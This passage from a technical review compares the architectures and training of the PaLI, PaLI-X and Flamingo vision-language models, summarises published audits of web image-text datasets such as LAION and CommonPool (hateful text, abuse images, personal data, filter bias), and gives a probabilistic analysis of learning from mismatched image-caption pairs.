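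### PaLI: one interface and eight tasks

PaLI's design is simpler. Its image encoder, ViT-e, is a transformer with 3.9 billion weights that divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 rows of 16 patches. All 256 patch features become visual tokens and enter the language model, mT5-XXL, together with the text, so PaLI needs neither a resampler nor gates. mT5-XXL has 13 billion weights, split between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the visual tokens and the text, and each token can draw on every other. The decoder writes the answer one token at a time.

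In every task, the model takes an image and a query and generates text. For a photograph of a clock radio, the query "Answer in EN: what time is it according to this radio" produced the answer "1254". To locate objects, PaLI writes the corners of a box as numbers from 0 to 999, followed by the object's name. Because all tasks share the same format, one network can learn from eight of them at once.

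| Task | Examples, in millions | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a web caption from its first part | 1,000 | Alt-text from the filtered web pairs |
| Caption an image in one of 35 languages | 100 | Conceptual Captions and machine translations of it |
| Write out the text visible in an image | 100 | An automatic text-reading service |
| Answer a question about an image | 100 | Questions and answers generated from Conceptual Captions |
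| Write a question that has a given answer | 100 | The same questions and answers |
| Fill gaps in a text without an image | 100 | The original text |
| List objects or decide whether named ones are present | 50 | Object labels |
| Locate objects | 16 | Boxes in three public datasets |

For the first task, the program cuts each alt-text at a random point. If the alt-text is "motorcycle front wheel", the query might contain "motorcycle" and the correct answer would be "front wheel". The query also gives the language and the number of words already supplied.

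Four of the tasks, which contain 1.3 billion of the 1.57 billion examples, use answers derived from alt-text. The generated questions add variety but no new facts, so they omit whatever the captions regularly omit. If no caption mentions how many dogs there are, no generated question can ask about it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PaLI may describe crowded scenes incompletely because most of its source data does. They added the object tasks partly to counter this. Those tasks also include questions whose correct answer is "No", which web captions almost never provide.

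Chen and colleagues tested what each task contributes by training the 3-billion-weight PaLI on 200 million examples, leaving out one task at a time.

| Left out | COCO captions | English captions, Crossmodal-3600 | Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | General questions (VQAv2) | Writing questions, without further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 141.4 | 93.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 96.7 |
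| Completing web captions | −1.0 | −6.3 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −10.4 |
| Both object tasks | −0.5 | −2.9 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −15.0 |
| Writing out visible text | +0.9 | +1.6 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −4.2 |

The PaLI paper concludes that completing web captions appears to be the most critical training task across all the tests. This holds for captioning and for reading text in images, but on VQAv2 and question writing, leaving out the object tasks lowered results more than leaving out web captions did, slightly in one case and clearly in the other. The object tasks supply only 4% of the examples, against 64% for web captions, so a small amount of data with explicit statements about objects can have a large effect. The training text also shapes the style of the output, which may be why captions improved when PaLI was trained without the task of writing out signs and labels.

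PaLI was first trained for one pass over its 1.6 billion examples, which updated the language model while the image encoder stayed frozen. A short second phase on 10 million examples raised the image resolution to 588 by 588 pixels and trained all the weights. An image of that size yields 1,764 visual tokens, so small print spans more tokens than at the lower resolution.

### PaLI-X: larger parts and more kinds of supervision

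For PaLI-X, Google enlarged the image encoder to 22 billion weights (ViT-22B) and the language part to 32 billion. The training mixture grew to 13 tasks, with new ones including captioning short videos, reconstructing a web page's structure from a screenshot, and locating objects that another model had marked, often hundreds in one image.

Chen and colleagues also wanted PaLI-X to learn from examples in its input, as Flamingo does. They grouped image-text pairs by web address, which gave 75 million groups and some 400 million images in total, about five per group. The model has to predict the alt-text of some images in a group from the other images and their alt-texts. Flamingo learned to use examples from whole web pages with their running text, while PaLI-X sees only the images and their alt-text. But each alt-text belongs to a known image, so there is no need to choose at random which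 image a text goes with.

As the number of examples in the input grows, the new image gets a smaller share of the attention. Flamingo avoids this problem by attending to only one image at a time. In an earlier 3-billion-weight model, the COCO score fell from 83.4 with four examples to 66.3 with sixteen. Chen and colleagues solved this by multiplying the attention on the new image and its query by the number of examples. With this change, the score rose slightly as examples were added, from 82.1 to 84.5.

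The image encoder had been trained to classify labelled pictures, which seldom required reading text. Before joining it to the language model, Chen and colleagues therefore trained it further on web images in which an automatic service had detected text. For each token in a large vocabulary, the encoder had to predict whether that token appears anywhere in the image. Order doesn't matter, so the headlines "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same correct answer. They chose this task because it resembles the classification task the encoder had already been trained on. The model is trained on word order later, when it writes out the text in images.

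With a small language model attached, this extra training raised accuracy from 36.1% to 38.9% on TextVQA and from 42.6 to 47.0 on ST-VQA, another test about text in images. Accuracy on VQAv2, where few questions involve reading, rose from 68.9% to 69.8%.

The full model was then trained in two stages. In the first, it trained on 2.2 billion examples drawn from all 13 tasks at 224 by 224 pixels, with the image encoder frozen. In the second, it trained only on reading text and locating objects, while the resolution rose to 448, 672 and finally 756 pixels a side. At the highest resolution, an image takes up 2,916 visual tokens, more than 45 times as many as in Flamingo.

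Keeping all the visual tokens takes a lot of computation but improves results. In a version with 700 million weights, averaging each image's visual tokens lowered the COCO score with four examples from 61.7 to 56.3.

### What freezing protects

Flamingo's developers froze both ready-made parts, about 90% of the largest model's weights. Their ablations on the smallest model show what happens otherwise.

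| Setting | Overall score | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts frozen | 70.7 | 86.5 | 55.8 |
| Language model trained further | 62.7 | 81.2 | 47.4 |
| Language model trained further, with text-only data added | 68.6 | 83.0 | 53.3 |
| Language model trained from random weights | 57.8 | 74.8 | 45.6 |
| Image encoder trained further | 68.1 | 83.5 | 55.1 |
| Image encoder trained from random weights | 61.4 | 74.5 | 52.7 |

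Training the language model further, instead of freezing it, lowers performance by 8.0 points, with a larger drop in question answering than in captioning. Alayrac and colleagues attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns from new data. Web captions are short and repetitive compared with the text Chinchilla was trained on. Mixing that text back into the training data recovered most of the loss, but freezing the model still gave better results and took less compute.

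The result helps to explain why PaLI could train its language model without losing much of its language ability. PaLI's training mixture includes 100 million text-only examples, and it scored 88.2 on SuperGLUE, a set of English language tests, compared with 89.3 for mT5-XXL. Freezing the image encoder during the main training helped PaLI slightly, by 0.5 points on COCO for the smallest version and 1.3 points for a version with 15 billion weights.

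PaLI-X showed a weakness that forgetting could explain. With 32 examples in the input, it narrowly beat Flamingo at captioning COCO images, 114.5 to 113.8, but answered only 57.1% of VQAv2 questions correctly against Flamingo's 67.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that training the language part reduced the model's ability to answer questions from examples. This matches Flamingo's ablation. But Flamingo's language model is also more than twice as large and was trained differently, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. After further training on VQAv2 examples, PaLI-X scores higher, at 86.0% to Flamingo's 82.0%.

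### How the three models divide their capacity

| | Flamingo | PaLI | PaLI-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the image encoder | 0.4 billion | 3.9 billion | 22 billion |
| Weights in the original language model | 70 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
| Image encoder's share of all weights | 0.5% | 23% | 40% |
| What the image encoder learned from | Web image-text pairs | Labelled images | Labelled images, then words detected in web images |
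| Visual tokens per image | 64 | 256 to 1,764 | 256 to 2,916 |
| Frozen in the main training | Image encoder and language model | Image encoder | Image encoder |

Flamingo's developers put nearly all of its weights into language, and PaLI's developers tested whether that was a good choice. Enlarging PaLI's language model by 12 billion weights raised the average over seven tests by 3.1 points. Enlarging the image encoder by only 2 billion then raised it by another 3.2. This benefit was barely visible when the encoders were tested alone on ImageNet. When Chen and colleagues fitted classifiers to ten labelled pictures per class, the larger encoder reached 85.2% and the smaller one 84.9%.

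Counting may need capacity in both the vision and language parts of the model. On plain questions such as "how many giraffes", accuracy at low resolution rose fairly steadily from 66.9% for a PaLI with 700 million weights to 81.3% for PaLI-X, which has 55 billion. On questions that add a description of what to count, accuracy barely changed between 700 million and 3 billion weights (55.6% and 56.7%), then rose to 65.5% at 17 billion and 71.0% at 55 billion. Chen and colleagues note that these questions require a model to connect the wording with particular parts of the image.

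### Labels or web text for the image encoder

The image encoders in PaLI and PaLI-X were trained largely on JFT, Google's internal collection of labelled images, while only Flamingo's was trained on web image-text pairs alone. JFT's labels are weak and were not fully checked, though they appear cleaner than web text. In *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of supervision directly. They trained otherwise similar encoders either on JFT's labels or on web pairs with SigLIP's sigmoid loss, then used each in the same PaLI setup.

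Image encoders trained on labels were better at classification on their own, but encoders trained on web image-text pairs performed better inside PaLI. With the largest encoder, training on web pairs instead of labels raised scores by only 0.4 points on COCO captions and 0.8 on VQAv2, but by 18.7 points on TextVQA, from 31.9 to 50.6. The gain was 15.1 points on RefCOCO, where a model has to outline the object that a phrase describes. Two smaller encoder sizes also showed large gains on TextVQA and RefCOCO.

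A likely reason is that a label names only the main object. Web text is less reliable, but it sometimes repeats the words on a sign or mentions where something is, and an encoder that has to match such text must keep that information. Alayrac and colleagues similarly found that short, label-like texts in the training data for Flamingo's encoder improved results on ImageNet but harmed image search, so they chose the encoder by its search results. The comparison in *PaLI-3* used encoders without PaLI-X's extra training in reading. That training would presumably have narrowed the gap on TextVQA, but the comparison offers no such explanation for the gain on RefCOCO.

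Richer but noisier text was therefore the better supervision for this purpose. Chen and colleagues built PaLI-3 with a 2-billion-weight encoder trained on web pairs. The full model has 5 billion weights and scored 79.5% on TextVQA without a separate text reader, against 71.4% for PaLI-X, which has eleven times as many weights.

### Classifying worse than their own encoders

On ImageNet, the largest Flamingo reached 77.3%. Its image encoder, used as a matching model with a text encoder that Flamingo leaves out, reached 77.9%. A gap this small could be due to chance on the 10,000 pictures in Flamingo's test, but Flamingo also used labelled examples, which the matching model did not have. For each picture, the program selected the 16 most similar of 5,000 labelled examples, put them in the input and averaged the results over six orderings of the examples. With 16 examples picked at random, Flamingo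 reached only 66.4%.

The gap is much wider for PaLI, which identified 72.1% of ImageNet pictures without labelled examples by scoring each class name as a possible continuation of "Photo of". When Chen and colleagues froze the same image encoder and trained a text encoder to match it, the two encoders together identified 85.4%. PaLI-X identified only 71.2%, although its image encoder is more than five times as large as PaLI's.

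Alayrac and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. The contrastive loss trains a model to match images with texts, and sorting pictures into named classes is a form of that matching. A text-generating model learns to continue text, and its choice of class also depends on how common a name is in writing and on the order of the examples. So when such a model misnames an object, the encoder may still have recognised it.

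### What the open models of 2025 and 2026 kept

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, from late 2025, combines ideas from Flamingo and PaLI. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says that its image encoder comes from SigLIP 2, so the encoder's training began with image-text pairs from the web, as it did for the encoders of Flamingo and PaLI-3. The training data also still includes web pages that interleave images and text. Like PaLI, Qwen3-VL feeds visual tokens into the language model alongside the text. A two-layer MLP merges each square of four neighbouring patches into one token, and larger images yield more tokens. Additional MLPs take features from three depths of the image encoder and add them to the first three layers of the language model.

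Current models no longer use Flamingo's Perceiver Resampler or gated cross-attention layers. The resampler clearly outperformed an MLP in Flamingo's ablation, but that result may not apply to designs without separate cross-attention layers. The resampler also outputs a fixed 64 tokens, which leaves little room for the pages of small print that current models have to read.

Freezing now lasts for only part of training. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the MLPs that connect the image encoder to the language model, on 67 billion tokens, keeping both of those components frozen. They then trained all the weights together on about a trillion tokens, including text-only data to preserve the language model's abilities. The trillion-weight scientific model in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) also uses an MLP to join a contrastively trained image encoder to its language model. Its encoder learned from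 about 300 million image-text pairs, a sixth as many as ALIGN used.

Some researchers still freeze both the image encoder and the language model throughout training. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains only a small MLP between an image encoder and a text-only language model, in one case the large model GLM-5.2. A strong language model can guess many answers from the question alone, so each test has a "blind" control, in which the same model gets the same question without the image. The difference in accuracy shows how much the image contributed.

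## Audits of the training data

Nobody has looked through all 1.8 billion image-text pairs in ALIGN's training data, which would take one person 57 years without a break at one pair a second. Researchers learn about such datasets from the developers' accounts of how they collected and filtered the data, and from audits, which count what appears in a sample. Outside researchers have audited public datasets instead, because Google and DeepMind have not released the data used to train ALIGN, Flamingo, PaLI and PaLI-X.

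### What ALIGN's rules let through

Jia and colleagues removed pornographic images, images with a side of 200 pixels or less, and images at least three times as long as they were wide. They also removed near-copies of test images and images with more than 1,000 alt-texts, which were presumably logos and placeholders. They dropped texts shared by more than ten images, texts shorter than three words or longer than twenty, and texts containing a rare word, meaning one outside the 100 million most frequent words and two-word combinations in the raw data. A list that long contains nearly every real word, so this last rule mainly removed machine-made strings such as "mggqpuwe-qdpd".

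Three of the published sample pairs show that the rules let through file names and website interface text as well as captions. "Motorcycle front wheel" has exactly three words, the minimum, so the equally accurate "front wheel" would have failed. "File london barge race 2 jpg" has six, because the number and the file ending count as words, and few other images are likely to have the same file name. The thumbnail label also passes because of its time stamp.

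The rules remove some uninformative text, but they cannot detect a random mismatch because none of them compares the image's content with the text. If a faulty web page swapped the texts of the motorcycle and the barge race, both pairs would still pass.

### The tenth of WebLI that PaLI used

For PaLI, Chen and colleagues scored how well each image in their WebLI collection matched its alt-text. WebLI contains 10 billion images and dates from 2021 and 2022. They took an image encoder trained on partly labelled images, froze it, and used a contrastive loss to train a text encoder to match it. Each pair's score was the similarity between its image and text embeddings. They trained PaLI on only the top-scoring tenth of the pairs.

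This kind of filter should remove most random mismatches, since text unrelated to the image rarely scores well. It is much less useful against systematic distortion. The text encoder presumably also learned from web pairs, so it will give common mislabellings high scores and the filter will keep them.

Chen and colleagues published a datasheet for WebLI, which answers a standard set of questions about how the dataset was made. They describe the data as noisy and likely to include offensive material, although they used classifiers to remove pornography and personal information. They answer "No" when asked whether the collection went through any ethical review.

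They also checked 112,782 randomly chosen examples with a Google analysis tool. Of the people in the images, 54% looked feminine and 46% masculine. In the texts, male pronouns were more common than female ones (38% against 30%), and most of the rest were "they" or "them". A pronoun may refer to somebody outside the picture, so the two sets of figures need not agree. The sample came from all of WebLI, and filtering may have changed the proportions in the tenth that PaLI used.

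Alayrac and colleagues, who trained Flamingo partly on ALIGN's pairs, write that the alt-text often describes the image poorly. They therefore added pairs whose texts are about two thirds longer on average. Longer texts have room for more detail, but length is not evidence of accuracy. Among the 185 million images from Flamingo's web pages, they found 1,314 possible copies of pictures from six test sets. Of these, 125 were exact copies. This is too few to have much effect on the test scores.

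### Hateful text in LAION

Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, founded the non-profit organisation LAION in 2021. LAION built open counterparts to datasets such as CLIP's training set by extracting image links and alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It then used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and kept the pairs above a cut-off.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021) was the first audit of LAION-400M, which has 414 million image-text pairs with a CLIP score of at least 0.3. The researchers typed queries into LAION's own search tool and found pornography and malign stereotypes in the results. This method proves that such material is present but can't measure how common it is, because the tool returns the images that best fit the query.

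For *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million alt-texts from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, a later English set of about two billion pairs. A program that detects racism and misogyny estimated the probabilities that each text was hateful, that it targeted particular people, and that it was aggressive. Depending on the threshold, up to 0.7% of the texts from LAION-2B-en counted as hateful, compared with up to 0.6% from LAION-400M. The highest rates were 0.25% and 0.2%, respectively, for targeted text, and 0.04% and 0.03% for aggressive text.

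The larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold. Birhane and colleagues report a relative increase of nearly 12%, in a rate below one percent. The absolute rate depends on what the program counts as hateful. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a political headline about spending on illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hostile but not hateful. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable because the same program scored both.

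The difference may have causes besides size. LAION had lowered its cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that this dataset also drew more on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. Collecting five times as many pairs brought in more than five times as many hateful texts. Some hateful texts remained even after strict filtering by LAION's labels for sexual or otherwise unsafe images, because those labels are based on the image alone.

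Birhane and colleagues also cite an analysis that found that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, or about 700 million pairs, were duplicates. Duplicates make errors less random, because each copy of a wrong caption pushes the model in the same direction.

### Child abuse images and the cleaned LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a set of 5.86 billion image-text pairs that includes LAION-2B-en, contained images of child sexual abuse. Thiel relied partly on hashes, short fingerprints computed from image files, which a program can compare with those of known abuse images without anyone viewing the files. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of abuse images as thousands, while *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) gives it as over a thousand. The higher figure may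 include suspected images that nobody had confirmed. LAION's own classifier for unsafe images had missed some of the abuse images.

Random sampling would have found very little of this material. If LAION-5B held a thousand such images, a sample of 12.8 million pairs would contain about two. Hash matching finds such images efficiently, but only those that somebody has already put on a list, so Thiel's count is a minimum.

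LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B without the links to the detected images, as Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. The cleaned version has since become a starting point for new datasets. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, includes only those LAION-2B-en images that also appear in a vetted "safe" edition of Re-LAION, a restriction that removed 1.29 million images. Its developers then ran three detectors of sexual and other unsafe content on their merged pool and removed the 1.19 million images that at least one detector flagged, which left 118.6 million.

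As a last check, the developers took a few known unsafe images, looked at the 100 most similar images in the pool and found nothing more to remove. The check would have missed unsafe images unlike the chosen examples, and the developers write that no filter can guarantee full coverage.

### Documents, faces and sexual text in CommonPool

CommonPool, from 2023, contains 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Its developers published it for experiments on filtering, so they removed unsafe material and duplicates but kept most mismatched pairs. In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded the links for a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, a thousandth of the dataset, and searched for personal information.

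Software alone could not reliably identify personal information. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and 3.3 million images with text, but it also mistook random strings of characters for identity and account numbers. Hong and colleagues therefore counted only what they had confirmed by eye. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's.

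An audit of CommonPool counted résumés in a sample of one-thousandth of the dataset. A keyword search of the text in the images found 3,634 downloadable candidates, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. Of these, 168 matched an online profile or news article about the same person on at least three details, such as employer, city and university. Allowing for sampling error, the audit's estimate for the whole dataset is between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. The true number of real people's résumés is probably higher, because the search used English keywords and many people have no public profile.

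CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, using boxes that a face detector drew in advance. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, from Amazon, on 100,000 random images. It found a face in 1,445 of them where the first had found none. The researchers checked these images and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings and 234 had no face. At that rate, the blurring misses at least 100 million images of people. Most of the missed faces measure less than 20 by 20 pixels, too small to identify anyone easily, but some are sharp, and 48 of the 854 images show young children.

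Finding such content in the training data does not establish whether it affects a model. For example, CommonPool's developers trained CLIP models on images with and without face blurring, and the two sets of models scored about the same. Models trained on the blurred images could still guess a person's race and gender well above chance. The developers suggest that either other parts of the image reveal race and gender or the blurring misses too many faces, but counting faces cannot determine which explanation is right.

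An earlier audit by some of the same researchers looked for sexual content. Hong and colleagues categorised a random sample of 100,000 websites, which supplied about 400,000 image-text pairs. Of these pairs, 4,104 came from sites with pornography, extremism or violence, although CommonPool's developers had already filtered the dataset for unsafe content. The researchers read the texts of those 4,104 pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit, 11 of which also passed a CLIP filter.

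| What the researchers counted | Pairs examined | Found | Published estimate for 12.8 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés matched to a real person (Hong and colleagues, 2025) | 12.8 million | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with faces that the blurring missed (Hong and colleagues, 2025) | 100,000 | 854 | 100 to 119 million |
| Sexually explicit texts (Hong and colleagues, 2024) | about 400,000 | 211 | 6.3 to 7.2 million |
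| Sexually explicit texts that pass a CLIP filter (Hong and colleagues, 2024) | about 400,000 | 11 | 250,000 to 450,000 |

The last range looks too narrow. With only eleven finds, sampling error alone gives a range of about 180,000 to 630,000, and the similarity between pairs from the same website widens it further. The estimate is also a minimum, because the researchers read only English texts from sites already categorised as unsafe and did not look at the images.

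### Whom the filters remove

Developers filter by CLIP score to remove mismatched pairs, but the score also depends on what CLIP has learned. In the same 2024 audit, Hong and colleagues applied the standard filter to 12.8 million CommonPool pairs, keeping the top-scoring 30%, and compared the pass rates of different groups. CommonPool doesn't record who appears in it, so the researchers inferred this from words in the captions, predictions from Amazon's face software, and each pair's language and website.

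English texts had the highest pass rate of any language, 48%. CLIP's training texts were English, so the filter may give an accurate Japanese caption a low score and remove it along with the mismatched pairs. Websites from Western countries also passed more often than others. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, 20 percentage points above the next.

Captions that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. The results for women differ between captions and faces. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, probably because text that mentions a woman is describing a picture. Among 11,000 images in which Amazon's software found exactly one face, the software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards.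 Images of women over 20 passed less often than images of men the same age, while images of girls and younger women passed more often than those of boys and younger men.

Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that groups already rare in the data lose a larger share of their images. The pattern does not hold for every group. When they used CLIP's embeddings to sort faces by race, images of white people made up two thirds of the total but had a lower pass rate than images of Black or Latino people. A low pass rate also does not prove that CLIP treats a group differently, because images of some groups may come from websites with worse alt-text, and even an unbiased filter would then remove more of them.

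The main lesson for vision-language models is that a CLIP filter removes random mismatches but introduces a systematic distortion, because it shifts the data towards English, the West and the style of stock photographs. Chen and colleagues filtered WebLI with different encoders and a stricter cut-off, so these pass rates do not apply to PaLI.

Taylor and colleagues found a related shift in a filter for beauty. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor gives each image a score for how attractive it is, and developers have used it to choose training images for generators such as Stable Diffusion. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, but only some 625,000 scored at least 6.5. For each identity word, the researchers computed

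$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{P(\text{score of at least 6.5}\mid\text{word in caption})}{P(\text{score of at least 6.5})}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if images with a given word in their captions reach the higher score as often as images in general, and negative if they reach it less often. "Woman" had the highest PMI of the words tested. Words for men, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people appeared in high-scoring captions less often than chance would predict. Of the high-scoring captions, 15,706 mentioned women, 102 had the word "gay" and none had "non-binary".

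The predictor was trained mainly on ratings by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum in New York, none of the 13,054 images from the Islamic art department scored 6.5 or higher, nor did any from the African, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman departments. This is partly because many of these images show objects, while the predictor gives its highest scores to realistic paintings and photographs.

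### How many pairs are mismatched

Web data is nearly always described as noisy, but most figures for the amount of noise are indirect. Jia and colleagues mark one of their six random sample texts as clearly noisy. They meant this as an illustration, and six texts are too few for a useful estimate, since one in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, which found that 22.1% of images had no alt-text and that 10.9% of those with alt-text had something as uninformative as "text" or "blank". ALIGN's three-word minimum would have removed most of these uninformative labels. The survey checked only the wording, not whether it matched the image, so a well-written description of the wrong picture would count as good.

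Filters discard a much larger share of pairs. LAION's cut-off reduced 50 billion pairs to 5.86 billion, a loss of 88%. The standard filter for CommonPool discards 70%, and Chen and colleagues discarded 90% of WebLI. These percentages are not mismatch rates. Chen and colleagues chose their cut-off to balance quality against quantity, and LAION's and CommonPool's developers chose theirs because the resulting models did well on certain tests. Cut-offs also differ between datasets, so a CLIP score of 0.29 was too low for LAION-400M but high enough for LAION-2B-en.

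A direct estimate would require people to judge whether each text fits its image in a random sample of pairs. A thousand pairs would be enough to estimate the rate of mismatches to within about three percentage points. The judges would need firm definitions to decide, for example, whether "st oswalds way and shops" fits a street scene. They would also have to record unrelated texts separately from texts that are vague or wrong in a detail, because only the unrelated texts are random mismatches. A mismatch is harder to define for Flamingo's web pages, because Alayrac and colleagues note that on some pages there may be no right answer as to which image a text belongs to.

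### Data that outsiders cannot check

Birhane and colleagues list ALIGN's dataset among those that independent researchers cannot audit. Chen and colleagues say they will not share WebLI with third parties, and Alayrac and colleagues describe Flamingo's data as proprietary. Findings about LAION and CommonPool suggest what these datasets may contain, since all of them draw largely on alt-text from the public web. But the filters differ, and ALIGN's pairs went through no similarity filter, so random mismatches are probably more common there than in LAION.

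Developers have disclosed their training data less often since the audits began. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI named LAION as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but described the data for a 2024 version only as varied, partly synthetic and partly public. They suspect that criticism of the earlier datasets is one reason. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could make developers more secretive, but point out that most already were.

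Public datasets also become harder to check over time, because LAION and CommonPool consist of links to images. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample of CommonPool, two years after its release, 21.4% of the links failed. About a third of the failures were dead links, and nearly a fifth occurred because the website refused access. A new auditor could no longer see these images, although anyone who had downloaded them in 2023 could still train on them.

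## Mathematical analysis of learning from mismatched pairs

Nobody has measured what share of web pairs are random mismatches, but basic probability is enough to work out how a given share would affect an ideal learner, one with unlimited data and encoders that can produce any pattern of scores. The worked examples below use illustrative probabilities.

### The scores an ideal matching model would give

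To lower the contrastive loss, a model has to identify the true partner in a list of candidates, as *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) describes it. Suppose the list for image $x$ holds one text from its own page and many from random pages. By Bayes' rule, the probability that text $y_i$ is the partner is

$$P(i)=\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\sum_j r(x,y_j)},\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

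Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability of drawing this image and this text as a pair, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities of drawing each by itself. If $r$ is 100, the text is 100 times as likely to appear beside this image as beside a random image. If $r$ is 1, the two are unrelated.

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The model's probabilities have the same form as $P(i)$, with $e^{s/\sigma}$ in place of $r$, so the best score $s$ at temperature $\sigma$ satisfies

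$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\sigma}=\log r(x,y)+\text{constant}$$

In *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) state this result for the two-sided loss of CLIP and ALIGN. They also show that if $s/\sigma$ is never off by more than $\Delta$, the loss of a classifier built from the text embeddings changes by at most $2\Delta$.

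SigLIP's yes-or-no loss leads to nearly the same answer. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), the best output is $\log r$ plus the logarithm of the odds that a pairing is real. In a batch of 16,384 pairs, those odds are 1 to 16,383. Their logarithm is −9.7, close to the initial value of −10 that SigLIP's developers gave the shift $b$.

Now let a share $\eta$ of the pairs be random mismatches. The learner then sees the pair $(x,y)$ with probability $(1-\eta)\,p(x,y)+\eta\,p(x)\,p(y)$. Each image and each text is as common as before, so dividing by $p(x)\,p(y)$ gives

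$$r_{\text{noisy}}=(1-\eta)\,r+\eta$$

With $\eta=0.3$, a ratio of 100 becomes 70.3 and a ratio of 0.01 becomes 0.307. The noisy ratio always rises with the true one, so an ideal model would still rank the texts for an image correctly.

However, the better text's ratio falls from 10,000 times the worse text's to 229 times. At ALIGN's final temperature of 1/64, the gap between their scores shrinks from 0.144 to 0.085.

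Most of that loss occurs at low ratios. A text that never accompanies an image has a true ratio of 0 and a noisy ratio of 0.3, which is almost the same as the 0.307 for a text whose true ratio is 0.01. Random mismatch therefore does little harm when a model has to pick the best text, but more when it has to distinguish an impossible text from an unlikely one.

### The captions an ideal generator would write

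A text-generating model reaches its lowest average loss when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. With random mismatch, it therefore gives text $y$ the probability

$$p_{\text{noisy}}(y\mid x)=(1-\eta)\,p(y\mid x)+\eta\,p(y)$$

Suppose a photograph contains no table, and correctly paired captions would mention one with probability 0.001, while captions in general do so with probability 0.05. With $\eta=0.3$, the learner mentions a table with probability $0.7\times0.001+0.3\times0.05=0.0157$, about 16 times the correct value. The learner also mentions tables too rarely when they are present. If correctly paired captions mention one 60% of the time, the learner does so only 43.5% of the time.

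These are averages over whole captions. As the model writes, the first words, $w$, can reveal that a caption belongs to another picture. Once they are on the page, the probability that the caption is a mismatch is, again by Bayes' rule,

$$\eta_w=\frac{\eta}{(1-\eta)\,r(x,w)+\eta}$$

If the opening fits the photograph well, with a ratio of 100, the probability of a mismatch drops from 30% to 0.4%. Assuming the opening has no other bearing on tables, the learner then mentions the absent table with probability 0.0012, which is almost right. If the ratio is 0.01 instead, the probability of a mismatch rises to 98%, and the probability of mentioning the table rises to 0.049.

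An ideal learner would thus mention a table that isn't there mainly in captions that describe a different picture from the start. Random mismatch is a poor explanation for a caption that describes a photograph well and then adds one object that isn't in it. More likely, the added object usually appears alongside the others, or the network falls short of the ideal learner.

The same reasoning applies to PaLI's task of completing an alt-text from its first part. If the first part is unrelated to the image, the best way to lower the loss is to predict the rest from the text alone.

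### When the captions are wrong in the same way

Systematic distortion changes $p(x,y)$ itself. Suppose 60% of captions for photographs of women doctors say "nurse" and 40% say "doctor", and that both words are equally common overall. The ratio for "nurse" is then 1.5 times the ratio for "doctor". In a sample of ten such photographs, "doctor" would still outnumber "nurse" about one time in six. In a sample of a thousand this would almost never happen, so a model learns the error more reliably from the larger dataset.

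Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, prove a theorem about captions that omit or misstate what an image shows. In their model, an image has properties such as shape, size and colour. A caption leaves some out and randomly misstates others, so that a black cat may become "red". At the minimum of an idealised contrastive loss, the embeddings keep all the information about the properties that captions report faithfully and none about the rest. Cai and colleagues conclude that what captions omit or alter is lost "regardless of dataset size", although scale may average out sporadic errors.

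In the theorem, the learned embedding leaves out details that captions sometimes get wrong, even if those details affect the ratio $r$. If captions get the colour wrong 30% of the time, for example, colour still affects $r$, and an unrestricted learner would use it. The theorem's embedding has no room for colour because it is assumed to have exactly as many entries as there are faithfully reported properties.

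The result is firmer when captions omit a property completely. In the simulations, such a property became partly predictable only when it was correlated with a reported one. For example, a model could learn something about the colour of bananas from captions that only name the fruit.

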